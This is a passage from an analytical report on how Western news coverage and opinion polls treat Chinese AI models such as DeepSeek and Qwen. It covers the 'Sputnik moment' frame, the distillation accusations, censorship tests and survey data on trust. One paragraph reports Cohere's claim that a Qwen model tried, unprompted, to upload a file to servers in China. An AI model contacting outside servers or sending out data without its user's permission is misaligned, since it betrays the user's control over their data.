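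Another group of researchers tested whether AI news becomes more negative when China is part of the story. They gathered articles published between May 2023 and May 2024 in 12 countries, including the United States, Australia, Italy and Romania. For each country they compared articles about AI with articles about both AI and China. Between 60% and 75% of the coverage was negative, and mentioning China made no substantial difference. A country's public opinion of China did not predict the tone of its coverage either. This is evidence against a strong country-of-origin effect in the news, but the articles predate R1, and Chinese AI then had few products that a Western reader might use. The negative share is also about twice Piper and Pearman's North American figure. These percentages depend so much on the software that they are useful for comparisons within a study but not between studies.

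No large study seems to have measured what share of Western articles used each of the main frames, or to have compared coverage of the launches of R1 and an American model using the same coding rules. There is even less research on coverage of later Chinese models. The frames are easier to trace, because each goes back to particular articles and statements.

### The "Sputnik moment"

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, and Americans feared that they had fallen behind in space technology. News coverage of AI had already used the comparison before Andreessen applied it to DeepSeek. *Contending Frames*, a study published years before R1 by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, searched 7.9 million articles from 325 news sources for four ways of describing AI. One was competition, and the expressions that counted as examples of it included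 "Sputnik Moment", "arms race" and "Cold War".

Some newspapers adopted the Sputnik comparison outright. The New York Sun's *DeepSeek*, an editorial subtitled "The New Sputnik Moment", said that "the Chinese Communists are further along than expected" in AI. Technology leaders and government officials took up the theme, according to The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI 'Arms Race' With China* (2025). Its full title adds that the arms race brings the companies money, so executives who tell Washington that China is catching up have a financial interest in the claim, though they may also believe it.

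Others rejected the Sputnik comparison within weeks. RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, from a British defence think tank, argued that the release was alarming but not a turning point. Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, a column for the British newspaper *The Observer*, thought that the analogy revealed "less about DeepSeek than about American neuroses". European technology executives were also calmer. Semafor's *European AI firms encouraged by DeepSeek in scramble to catch up* reported that they saw hope for companies without billions to spend, and one of them, Andreas Cleve, complained of a fixation on "the geopolitical story". These few articles cannot establish a transatlantic divide, but they fit what techno-nationalism would predict, because DeepSeek threatened a lead that the US had and Europe did not.

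The Sputnik comparison is unusual among the negative descriptions of Chinese models because it implies respect for the product, since Sputnik frightened people by successfully reaching orbit.

News media continued to present AI as a race after R1 was no longer news. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), a report by the media-analysis company CARMA, covers 6,006 articles about AI published in the first half of 2026 by 500 leading outlets in 45 countries and territories. The "AI arms race", driven by rivalry between the United States and China, was one of the four main narratives, along with productivity, the need for guardrails and AI as a trusted partner. American companies appear in the arms race too, but for American readers they are on their own country's side.

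### The accusation of copying

Within days of the market fall, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's model to train a competitor. In distillation, the technique at issue, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains another model to produce similar answers. The second model gains some of the first one's ability at much lower cost.

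The claim that R1 had learned from ChatGPT's answers conflicted with the admiring story about cheap and clever engineering. If it was true, OpenAI's spending had paid for part of DeepSeek's achievement, and the low price was less impressive. The House of Representatives' committee on competition with China later accused DeepSeek of stealing from American models, in a report called "DeepSeek Unmasked". OpenAI repeated the accusation to American lawmakers in early 2026, according to *Chinese AI Models Push Pro-Beijing Narratives, Reports Reveal* (2026).

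CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster, replied that distillation is widely used and that talk of theft was a media storyline with little verifiable evidence. Both sides have an obvious interest in the dispute, but their claims conflict less than they seem to. Distillation is a standard technique that developers often use on their own models. OpenAI's complaint is that a rival used it on a service whose terms forbid customers from using its output to build competing models.

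Viola Zhou, who covers China's technology industry for the news site Rest of World, gave the *Columbia Journalism Review* a less dramatic account. She said DeepSeek had built on earlier Silicon Valley research that used many chips, and that researchers commonly take each other's work in new directions.

The accusation casts doubt on DeepSeek's honesty, not on R1's competence. American developers face similar doubts, since Sanchis lists copyright disputes among the common negative stories about AI. The injured party in those disputes is usually an author or publisher, but in the DeepSeek story it was an American company and the accused was Chinese, so a commercial complaint could easily become a national one.

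### The censorship test as a news story

A reporter can test a Chinese chatbot for censorship with a free account and a question about Tiananmen Square. Journalists did this with Baidu's Ernie Bot in 2023 and with DeepSeek as soon as it became famous. Some also asked an American model the same questions. The aggregator Ground News grouped one such story, *DeepSeek’s new AI chatbot and ChatGPT answer sensitive questions about China differently*, with 247 articles, at least one of which was about the price of Chinese technology rather than censorship. The New York Times (2025) reported on 31 January that researchers had found Chinese propaganda in DeepSeek's answers.

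The strengths of this kind of story are that anyone can repeat the test and that the journalist knows the correct answer in advance. But the journalist picks the questions the model is most likely to fail, so the result cannot show how often an ordinary user would run into censorship. Refusals make the best headlines, though they may be the smaller part of the problem. Researchers at the University of Southern California told ChinaFile that R1 flatly refused fewer than 2% of more than 600 politically sensitive questions, and that evasive or propaganda-like answers were more common.

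A recent example, which CBS News published on 2 October 2026, is Josh Boswell's *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*. According to its summary line, Qwen "has no memory of Tiananmen Square" and no tolerance for Winnie the Pooh, a character often used to mock Xi Jinping. The opening paragraph describes the model as downloaded more than 3 billion times, used by Airbnb and Uber, and "embedded with China-friendly narratives and programmed for censorship". Boswell then reports that Qwen does not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong.

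The underlying test measures whether Qwen will state well-documented facts that the Chinese government suppresses. This is a fair test of a widely used model, and a failure matters to a student writing an essay on Hong Kong. Readers learn less from the top of the story about how a failure affects everyone else. Qwen is a family of models, and the headline, summary and opening paragraph do not identify the version tested or the language of the questions.

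The number of users is smaller than the 3 billion downloads, because one programmer or automated system may download the same model many times. Mentioning Airbnb and Uber could also suggest that their customers receive censored answers, although business uses seldom touch on politics. Unlike the earlier tests of DeepSeek against ChatGPT, the opening gives no American result for comparison. The word "programmed" implies that someone deliberately built in the censorship. Some of it may be deliberate, since Chinese law restricts what AI services may produce. But a model can also pick up a slant from text that censors have already filtered, and readers cannot tell the two causes apart from a list of its answers.

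### Old stereotypes and documented concerns

Critics argue that much of this coverage fitted DeepSeek into an existing story about China. In the CJR interview, Zhou said mainstream reporting often stereotypes every Chinese business, and even every individual, as acting to compete with America. The DeepSeek researchers she followed on X instead seemed proud of a scientific result and eager to discuss it with American colleagues.

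*DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, rejected the Sputnik comparison but described the release of models by three other Chinese labs before the Lunar New Year as "likely to be orchestrated by the Chinese government". Companies hurrying to finish before a national holiday could have produced the same timing.

Part of the problem is practical. Zhou explained that foreign outlets struggle to get journalists' visas for China, and that Chinese citizens usually cannot work there as correspondents for foreign media. Chinese executives avoid English-language reporters because they fear their words will end up in a story about US–China rivalry. Their silence makes journalists rely more on officials and analysts, who tend to talk about rivalry, and may also make coverage less positive. *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three leading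 American newspapers, found that coverage of AI was generally cautious but more positive in articles where only developers or vendors discussed their own tools.

Other critics see an older cultural pattern. At a University of Michigan panel on DeepSeek, Tara Fickle, a scholar of Asian American studies, described "techno-Orientalism", a Western habit of imagining East Asia as futuristic and dehumanised. The historian Ian Shin compared the alarm with American hostility to Japan in the 1980s, when Japanese carmakers were overtaking American ones. Nguyen (2025), in *Sociotechnical imaginaries and digital orientalism in social media discourses*, notes that such images can be flattering as well as hostile. Commentary on Chinese technology was largely admiring in the early 2000s and turned mostly hostile in the later 2010s, as China came to look like a challenger.

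Several of the reported concerns are documented. Under its own policy, DeepSeek stores users' data in China, and Chinese rules require AI services to respect political limits. *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), an article on the website anoni.net, describes a study in the journal *PNAS Nexus* that put 145 political questions to Chinese and non-Chinese models. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more errors. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, so the choice of language, which the CBS opening omits, could affect the result. The gap between languages was smaller than the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models. Yaqiu Wang, a researcher at the University of Chicago, told ChinaFile that comparing Chinese censorship with the safety rules of American models is a "well-worn false equivalence", because the Chinese limits come from the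 state and nobody can appeal against them.

Some alarming stories have limited support. *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reported a warning from Nick Frosst of the Canadian AI company Cohere that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". A model by itself only produces text, but a program that lets it run commands can turn that text into an upload, even from a machine its user controls. If the finding held up, it would weaken the usual argument that a downloaded model keeps data local. However, the result was rare in Cohere's test, and Cohere sells competing models.

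Criticism of stereotypes and evidence of censorship can both be valid. Commentators rely on the stereotype when they infer a company's motives from its nationality, for example by assuming that a start-up's release date is government strategy. The *PNAS Nexus* result is based on what the models did. A newspaper can report that result accurately and still mislead its readers if it reports little else.

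### Whether coverage changes opinion

News clearly affects what people talk about (Bluesky posts jumped when the market fell, for example), but its effect on their opinions of Chinese models is much less certain.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that left-leaning newspapers wrote more about fairness and inequality in AI, while centre-right ones stressed competitiveness and national leadership. European surveys have found that such differences in coverage correspond to differences in readers' views. This link doesn't show that the articles changed anyone's mind, because people choose their newspapers, and a reader who already worries about national decline may pick one that emphasises it.

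The timing of the coverage also doesn't show that the press turned users against DeepSeek. Negative Reddit posts rose in the same weeks as the rush of stories about DeepSeek's censorship and alleged copying, but those posts were mostly about error messages and failed log-ins.

According to CARMA, the optimistic share of AI coverage fell from 57% in 2025 to 47% in the first half of 2026, while public trust in AI rose from 26% to 30%. Sanchis suggests in one place that everyday use now shapes opinion more than headlines do, and in another that stories about AI as a trusted partner may be winning people over. The two explanations conflict on how much coverage matters, but both fit the figures, which cover AI as a whole and not Chinese models in particular.

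Some readers also know the critical stories and reject them. ChinaFile found Reddit users who mocked the censorship reports, and one who wrote that China's "internal matters are not mine" and that he just wanted a computer. A popular image on Reddit showed Chinese labs as a small swordsman facing a giant named "closed source big tech", which reverses the roles in the Sputnik story. None of these studies ran the experiment needed to find out how many people the coverage persuades. Researchers would have to give randomly chosen readers different articles about DeepSeek, one about the race with China and another about its engineering, and then ask whether they would use it.

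## Polls about countries: who leads in AI and whose models are trusted

Pollsters try to represent the whole public, including people who have never used a chatbot, whereas Reddit users and journalists are a small and unusual part of it. A 2026 poll of 15 countries found that in Canada, Britain and France, more people thought China was ahead in AI than thought the United States was. But across the 15 countries, more people distrusted Chinese models than trusted them, and the reverse was true of American models.

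### Who people think is ahead

The British research firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for a poll published in June 2026. GZERO Media (2026) lists eight advanced economies (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Poland, Japan and Singapore) and seven emerging ones (Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam). The firm is not linked to Public First Action, a political group that Anthropic backs. In *People around the world see a winner on AI*, Dahlkamp (2026) reported for Politico that the United States came out ahead in AI only at home and in Japan, India and Vietnam. People in the other 11 countries put China first.

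Press reports differ on how many people chose China. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that "a clear majority" did so in each of the 11 countries. The national figures in Wilkins's *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI* contradict this. The last column below leaves out everyone who named neither country.

| Country | US ahead | China ahead | Named neither | China's share among those who named one |
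|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 51% | 24% | 25% | 32% |
| Mexico | 36% | 49% | 15% | 58% |
| Canada | 27% | 40% | 33% | 60% |
| France | 27% | 40% | 33% | 60% |
| Britain | 26% | 44% | 30% | 63% |

In Mexico, Canada, France and Britain, more people chose China than chose the United States, but China did not have a majority in any of them. The Next Web's wording would be right for these four countries only among people who named one of the two. Germans were the least likely to put the United States ahead, at 23%.

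A question about "AI" also covers more than chatbots. Respondents who think of factory robots or facial recognition may have good reasons to name China that have nothing to do with DeepSeek. Those who meant chatbots were overrating China, because the best American language model was still months ahead of the best Chinese one at the time. In either case, a large share of Westerners no longer hold the old stereotype that Chinese technology must be an inferior copy.

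### Two polls of Americans that disagree

A week after Politico reported the Public First results, Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, began asking Americans a similar question and got nearly the opposite answer. Its report, *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), covers 3,488 adults surveyed between 22 and 28 June.

| | US more advanced | About equal | China more advanced | Not sure |
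|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 12% | 18% | 36% | 33% |
| Men | 18% | 22% | 31% | 29% |
| Women | 7% | 14% | 41% | 37% |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 17% | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 9% | 16% | 43% | 32% |
| Use chatbots | 16% | 20% | 36% | 28% |
| Do not use chatbots | 9% | 16% | 36% | 38% |

Americans put their own country ahead in AI by two to one in Public First's poll, but put China ahead by three to one in Pew's. Sampling error can explain very little of the difference. If Public First divided its sample evenly by country, it questioned about 1,200 Americans, and its margin of error would be about three percentage points. Pew's margin is smaller.

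The answer options explain more of the gap between the two polls, but not all of it. Public First's three figures for Americans add up to 100%, which leaves no room for people who think the two countries are level. Pew offered that answer, and 18% chose it. If all of them had chosen the United States instead, its share in Pew's survey would have risen from 12% to 30%. Pew also had 8 points more "not sure" answers than Public First had "don't know" answers. If those 8 points had gone to the United States too, its share would have reached 38%, still 13 points short of Public First's 51%. China would have remained at 36%, compared with 24% in Public First's poll. Even on these assumptions, which favour the explanation as much as possible, about one American in eight would have to answer "China" to Pew and "the United States" to Public First.

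Differences in who was surveyed seem unlikely to fully explain the rest. A pollster who recruits volunteers online will probably reach more chatbot users, for example, but in Pew's survey chatbot users also put China ahead by more than two to one. China led in every other group in the table too, though by less among men and Republicans. Republican men who use chatbots are the people most inclined to favour the United States on every count. If the three differences from the average simply add up, about 27% of them would name the United States and 25% would name China, so even a sample made up entirely of such men would fall far short of 51%.

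The remaining possible explanations for the gap are the wording of the question and the questions asked before it. Pew asked which country is "more advanced" in developing AI. Press accounts of Public First's poll refer variously to capability and innovation, to leading, and to being the dominant AI superpower. An American who hears "dominant" may think of ChatGPT and the companies behind it, while "more advanced" may bring to mind videos of Chinese robots. This is a guess, which a pollster could check by putting both versions to the same sample. But opinions that change so much with the phrasing are probably weak, and between a quarter and a third of Americans in each poll said they did not know, so neither 51% nor 12% is a safe figure for how many Americans think their country leads.

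Comparisons within Pew's survey are more reliable, because everyone answered the same question. Democrats were 13 points more likely than Republicans to name China. President Trump had said earlier that month that "we are leading China by a lot", and Republicans may have been more inclined to believe him, though only 17% of them agreed. Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to name the United States and less likely to be unsure, but the same share of each group named China.

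### Whose models people trust

Public First also asked whose models people trusted. Japanese models came first with a net trust score of +22, American models second at +16, and Chinese models tenth at −8 (Chen, 2026, *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*). According to The Next Web, people trusted models from their own country more than any of these.

That preference could distort the ranking, because Public First polled Americans and Japanese but nobody in China, so Chinese models had no home supporters. But the distortion is limited. If each score is a simple average of the 15 countries, adding China would have raised the score for Chinese models from −8 to only about −1, even if everyone there trusted them. Similarly, even if every American trusted American models, the other 14 countries must have averaged +10 for the overall score to be +16. The United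 States would still be 18 points ahead of China among people who live in neither.

Chinese models had a net trust score of −8, but The Next Web describes China as attracting both strong trust and strong distrust. Some of this division is probably between countries. The 15 surveyed include Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, where Pew found in 2025 that more people trusted China to regulate AI than distrusted it. Western countries therefore probably pulled the average down, and net trust in Chinese models among Canadians or Germans may be well below −8. Opinion of American models seems to have been less divided. Outside the United States, 19% of people said they did not trust them. If that figure comes from the same question as the net scores, about a third of non-Americans trusted American models and about half expressed neither trust nor distrust.

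The Japanese score is the most surprising of the three. Few people outside Japan have ever used a Japanese chatbot, so they must be judging the country rather than its chatbots, an example of the country-of-origin effect. Perhaps they are influenced by Japan's reputation for reliable cars and appliances, or few of them fear what the Japanese government would do with an AI. The score also makes it hard to argue that Chinese models score badly just because people know them less well than American ones, since Japanese models are even less familiar.

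General liking for a country cannot explain the ranking on its own either. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026) tracks opinion in 20 countries, ten of which were also in Public First's poll. Across the 20, the median share with a favourable view of China rose from 32% in 2023 to 46% in 2026, while the share with a favourable view of the United States fell from 58% to 36%. Confidence in Xi Jinping rose from 19% to 31%, while confidence in the American president fell from 54% under Joe Biden to 21% under Donald Trump. For the full project, Pew Research Center (2026) interviewed 42,151 people in 36 countries between February and May, shortly before Public First published its results.

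Opinion in Canada shifted more than in most countries. WRVO (2026), an American public radio station, reported that 33% of Canadians now had a positive view of the United States, down from 57% three years earlier, while the share with a positive view of China rose from 14% to 44%. Trump had put tariffs on Canadian goods and suggested that Canada could become the 51st American state.

Public First found more trust in American models than in Chinese ones, even though by 2026 China was better liked than America, at least outside the United States. The comparison is imperfect because the polls about models and the polls about countries covered only some of the same places. Still, people seem able to dislike the American government and trust American chatbots, or to think well of China and hesitate over its chatbots. One reason may be that many of them already use the American products. Most people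 who told Public First they distrusted American models were still using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

The preference for home-made models in Public First's polling looks like consumer ethnocentrism, but it may equally reflect a wish for models that speak the local language or obey local laws. More than three-quarters of respondents thought it important to keep their data in their own country. For a Canadian, both ethnocentrism and wanting data kept at home count against American models as much as Chinese ones.

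### Trust in a government to regulate AI

Pew Research Center's polling on trust has concerned governments. For its 2025 report *How People Around the World View AI*, Pew asked 28,333 people in 25 countries how far they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively.

| | Median of 25 countries: trust | Median: do not trust | Americans: trust | Americans: do not trust |
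|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% | 43% | 40% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 44% | 47% |
| China | 27% | 60% | 13% | 76% |

Americans were among the least likely to trust China to regulate AI, though the Japanese were even less likely, at 7%. In every European country surveyed except Hungary and Italy, a majority had little or no trust in China to do so. In most of those countries, people broadly distrusted the United States as well, though less than they distrusted China. Around seven in ten Germans and Dutch people trusted the EU, as did majorities in Canada and Australia. According to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025), a median of 55% trusted their own country, slightly more than trusted the EU.

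Trust in China varied more with age than trust in the United States did. In 19 of the 25 countries, adults under 35 trusted China more than adults aged 50 and over did. In Spain, 54% of the younger group trusted China, compared with 21% of the older group. In several countries, part of the gap comes from older people who said they were unsure, not from distrust. Younger adults trusted the United States more than older adults did in only 10 countries. Young people in most countries have a better opinion of China in general, which may fully explain the age gap in trust in China on AI.

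Ideology mattered more for trust in the United States and the EU as AI regulators than for trust in China. In 15 countries, people on the right trusted the United States more than people on the left did, by 45% to 21% in Spain and 53% to 15% in Australia. Trust in the EU was sometimes lower on the right. In the Netherlands, 61% of people on the right trusted it, against 85% on the left, and in Germany 43% of supporters of the right-wing AfD did, against 78% of everyone else. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted their own government. Pew Research Center reports that trust in China differed by age but reports no differences by ideology. Europeans on the right may be more willing than those on the left to accept American leadership, without either side becoming more favorable to China.

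People who liked a country were also more likely to trust it to regulate AI. In Turkey, 55% of people who liked China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 21% of those who did not. For the United States, the figures were 57% and 12%. Few people know much about Chinese or American AI law, so many probably answered based on their general feelings about the country. Feelings about AI also affected the answers. In Mexico, 56% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted China to regulate it, compared with 32% of those who were mainly worried, and excited people tended to trust the other regulators more too. Part of any distrust of Chinese AI is therefore probably distrust of AI in general. This matters especially in the United States and Canada, which had the most pessimistic respondents in the Public First poll.

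Pew asked about regulators again in 2026, and China did much better in the results that made headlines. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) covers 37 countries, but the question about regulators seems to have gone to only some of them. *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that a median of 43% across seven middle-income countries trusted China, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. China came first in countries including Malaysia, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka. Moira Fagan, a researcher at Pew, said that views of China had improved in many middle-income countries over the past year, which probably raised its score.

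*China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), a story from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, includes the qualification "among 12 countries and regions" in its summary but not in its headline. The 43% is a median for middle-income countries, so it leaves out the United States, Canada and western Europe and does not describe Western opinion. It also does not show a rise from the 27% median of 2025, which covers a different set of countries. The 2025 figures remain the better guide to Western opinion, though they may now be too low because Canadians and many Europeans have since come to think more highly of China.

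Trusting a government to regulate AI is different from trusting a model. The EU got the best score of the three as a regulator, but it is home to few of the leading models, and a Dutch person who trusts Brussels to write good rules may use ChatGPT every day. Median trust in the United States as a regulator was 11 points below median distrust, while American models had a net score of +16 a year later. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), Pew found that 49% of American adults used chatbots, even though 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted companies to develop it responsibly.

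The word "effectively" adds to the difficulty. A respondent might believe that Beijing will control its AI companies effectively and dislike Chinese models for that reason. Another might trust DeepSeek's engineers but think that Chinese officials don't know how to supervise them. Still, trust in the regulator and trust in the product are more closely linked for Chinese models than for American ones, because the Chinese state limits what chatbots may say about politics.

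Pollsters get different answers even on the same subject. In a survey included in Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index report* (2026), 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI, compared with 44% in Pew's. A gap of a few points between two countries in different polls is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, but the 63-point gap between Americans' distrust and trust of China in a single poll is large enough to be meaningful.

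### How Americans feel about a Chinese lead

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI and are concerned about China taking the lead. The research institute RAND surveyed a representative sample of 2,000 Americans in spring 2025, soon after R1 appeared. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% rated their concern about China becoming the world leader in AI at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and 38% chose 10. Ratings of the importance of American leadership were almost identical, with 72% at 6 or higher and 37% at 10.

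RAND then compared the ratings with people's self-reported familiarity with AI, adjusting for sex, education and age. People who said they were more familiar with AI attached more importance to American leadership, but were about as worried about China as others. RAND concluded that the worry comes from a general view of China as a competitor and has little to do with AI itself, which would make it animosity or techno-nationalism.

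The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Self-rated familiarity is a poor measure of knowledge, and a person can have a specific fear about Chinese AI, such as surveillance, without having used a chatbot. Worry was already high, but that probably doesn't explain why it did not rise with familiarity, because ratings for American leadership were just as high and did rise. Still, the result is what one would expect if many Americans answered based on their existing opinion of China.

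A Pew Research Center survey of June 2026 found that 43% of Americans thought it extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in AI, and another 34% thought it somewhat important. The share who thought it extremely or very important was 56% among people aged 65 and over, compared with 26% among those under 30, and 54% among Republicans, compared with 34% among Democrats. If techno-nationalism turns Americans against Chinese models, the effect should be strongest among older people and Republicans.

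Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were divided over whether the country should slow AI development to reduce that risk if it might then fall behind. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead over China and other countries.

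These questions don't measure whether Americans would use a Chinese model. A person can worry about Chinese dominance and still download a Chinese app. RAND notes that DeepSeek's app topped both American app stores and that a third of American adults use TikTok.

### Capable but not trusted

On average, people in most of the countries polled credit China with the lead in AI but are wary of its models. The same individuals may not hold both opinions. In Britain, 44% put China ahead. If, hypothetically, half of Britons distrusted Chinese models, that half could include everyone who put China ahead, or it could consist entirely of people who named America or neither country. Public First could settle the matter by reporting how many of the people who named China as the leader also trusted its models.

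If the groups do overlap, the result is evidence against the idea that people distrust Chinese models because they expect poor quality. People who expected poor quality should not rate the makers as the most advanced in the world. The overlapping group's doubts would have to be about honesty and intentions, so they would lack human-like trust, and better test scores would do little to win them over.

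The link between liking China and trusting it on AI is also hard to interpret. Liking a country may lead people to trust its technology, but good experiences with DeepSeek may improve someone's opinion of China, and age may affect both attitudes. Pew's surveys take a new sample each time, so they cannot show which attitude changed first in any one person.

People do not always know why they distrust Chinese models, and privacy is a more respectable reason to give a pollster than dislike of a foreign country. Experimenters avoid relying on stated reasons by changing only the label on the same AI.

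## Polls about companies: DeepSeek beside American brands, and who may hold the data

People asked about "Chinese models" may have different products in mind, or none. When pollsters name DeepSeek, two-thirds of Americans have no opinion of it, and the rest are evenly split between trust and distrust. People are much more negative when asked about personal data, but on that question Europeans are almost as negative about American companies as about Chinese ones.

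### What Americans think of DeepSeek

The American polling company Morning Consult asks people every day whether they trust particular brands "to do the right thing". *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives US adults' answers about leading AI brands from March and April 2026. The table below shows six of those brands, with the last two columns calculated from the published percentages.

| | A lot | Some | No opinion | Not much | Not at all | Net trust | Trust among people with an opinion |
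|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 17% | 21% | 47% | 8% | 7% | +23 | 72% |
| OpenAI | 13% | 19% | 44% | 11% | 12% | +9 | 58% |
| Meta AI | 17% | 21% | 32% | 13% | 17% | +8 | 56% |
| Anthropic | 7% | 10% | 73% | 5% | 4% | +8 | 65% |
| DeepSeek | 6% | 10% | 68% | 7% | 9% | 0 | 50% |
| xAI | about 3% | 6% | 80% | 5% | 6% | about −2 | about 45% |

The chart has no figure for people who trust xAI a lot, so the 3% is 100 minus the percentages for the other answers.

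The phrase "do the right thing" suggests human-like trust more than functionality trust, so someone who finds DeepSeek useful could still answer "not at all".

Out of every 100 American adults, 16 trust DeepSeek, 16 distrust it and 68 have no opinion. Its net trust score is therefore zero, with or without the undecided. Leaving them out widens Anthropic's lead over DeepSeek in net trust from 8 points to 31, and OpenAI's from 9 to 16.

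On this measure DeepSeek sits between OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Morning Consult surveys between 700 and 5,000 people a month about each brand, so the figures for two months rest on at least 1,400 answers. Even at that minimum, OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek is too large to be chance, but DeepSeek's lead over xAI could be. xAI, an American company with a controversial owner, therefore does about as badly as DeepSeek. Reddit users similarly suspected both Grok and DeepSeek of serving someone's agenda.

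The American AI search company Perplexity is DeepSeek's closest match for familiarity. As with DeepSeek, 68% of Americans had no opinion of it, but 20% trusted it and 12% distrusted it. Being little known therefore can't explain DeepSeek's lower score. Its nationality may explain it, but the two companies have also had different news coverage. Perplexity never set off a stock-market fall, and few reporters have tested its answers about Tiananmen Square.

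Trust scores also depend on whether a poll names the company or its product. OpenAI's net trust was +9, but ChatGPT's was +18 in the same report. DeepSeek is the name of both a company and its chatbot, so it could reasonably be compared with either, and one comparison gives a gap twice as large as the other. Polls about Anthropic have a similar problem, since many people know the company only through Claude.

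Americans distrust AI companies in general, which limits how much of DeepSeek's 16% distrust could be due to its Chinese origin. Morning Consult ranked 3,198 brands by distrust among people who had heard of them. xAI came fifth, at 37%, and OpenAI, Meta AI and DeepSeek were among the 55 most distrusted. AI as a whole ranked tenth among 198 categories, a little below prescription medicines and above social media.

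Americans who have an opinion of DeepSeek are also more likely than others to use AI. For any given brand, the "no opinion" share was about 20 points higher among adults who don't use AI, so most non-users probably have no view of DeepSeek. Republicans gave AI brands a higher average net score than Democrats did (+18.8 against +10.9), but that average combines DeepSeek with nine American brands. Laughlin gives no party figures for DeepSeek alone, so we can't tell from the report whether Republicans, who care more about American leadership in AI, rate the Chinese company lower than Democrats do.

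### A year with little change

Trust in DeepSeek hardly changed between April 2025 and April 2026. Its net score fell by 1.5 points, less than OpenAI's (2.2), Meta AI's (5) or xAI's (5.5), while Anthropic gained 1.4 points and Gemini gained 6. Even if Morning Consult had surveyed 5,000 people about DeepSeek each month, a change of about 2 points could be due to chance. The fall for xAI is too large to be due to chance, even with 700 people a month.

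The comparison starts three months after R1's launch, so it doesn't capture any effect of the first headlines on DeepSeek's reputation. Americans' net trust in the company did not noticeably fall over the following year, despite more stories about censorship and copying. However, net trust would also stay stable if trust and distrust grew equally.

Awareness of DeepSeek has grown faster than its use. According to Morning Consult's 2026 briefing *Our Best Intel*, awareness rose by 5 points in about four months, to 30%, while active use rose by less than 1 point. Over the same period, awareness of Claude rose to 39%, and its active use rose by 4 points. When YouGov (2026) ranked the AI tools that American users most liked or preferred, no Chinese product was in the top ten.

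DeepSeek is probably even less familiar in other countries. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States in June and July 2025. On average, 20% recognised DeepSeek, more than recognised Claude or Perplexity. Trust was concentrated in a few American brands, with 29% trusting ChatGPT, 18% Gemini, 12% Copilot and 12% Meta AI. Most other brands were each trusted by fewer than 10%, mainly because few people had heard of them.

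### Europeans on who may hold their data

Cluster17's *Pan-European Pulse* (2026) asked a narrower question and got far more negative answers. The French pollster surveyed 6,698 adults in six EU countries online between 13 and 21 March 2026, for Politico and the consultancy beBartlet, and asked how much they trusted various organisations to handle their personal data responsibly. The first three columns of figures below combine people who distrusted the companies "somewhat" and "a lot", and the last two count only those who distrusted them "a lot".

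| | Distrust European firms | Distrust American firms | Distrust Chinese firms | Distrust American firms a lot | Distrust Chinese firms a lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six countries | 49% | 84% | 93% | 51% | 69% |
| Germany | 45% | 91% | 98% | 53% | 77% |
| France | 56% | 87% | 94% | 58% | 77% |
| Spain | 57% | 86% | 94% | 57% | 68% |
| Belgium | 41% | 87% | 93% | 45% | 68% |
| Italy | 49% | 85% | 92% | 53% | 61% |
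| Poland | 42% | 62% | 80% | 29% | 48% |

Cluster17 asked about technology companies, not AI models. Germans may have been thinking of TikTok, Huawei or the shopping app Temu when they answered about Chinese companies, so the 98% does not measure opinion of DeepSeek itself. The results also include no "don't know" answers, although those for other questions in the survey do. People with no settled view seem to have had to pick a side, which would make opinion look firmer than it is.

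Trust scores can vary greatly with the question asked. Only 9% of Germans trusted American technology companies with their data and 91% did not, a net score of −82. Yet Laughlin reports a net trust score of about +22 in Germany for ChatGPT, an American product, from surveys in the same spring. The gap of more than 100 points has several possible causes, because the two questions differ in subject, in whether they name a familiar product and in whether people could decline to answer. No comparable pair of figures exists for a Chinese product, but the German example is a reason not to use the 98% to predict how many Germans would refuse a Chinese chatbot.

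Comparisons within the table are safer. Across the six countries, 51% of people trusted European firms with their data. Distrust was 35 points higher for American firms than for European ones, but only 9 points higher for Chinese firms than for American ones. Since 84% of people already distrusted American firms, there was little room for a larger increase. The share who distrusted firms "a lot" is more informative. It was 17% for European firms, 51% for American and 69% for Chinese, so the step from American to Chinese firms was 18 points, about half the step from European to American.

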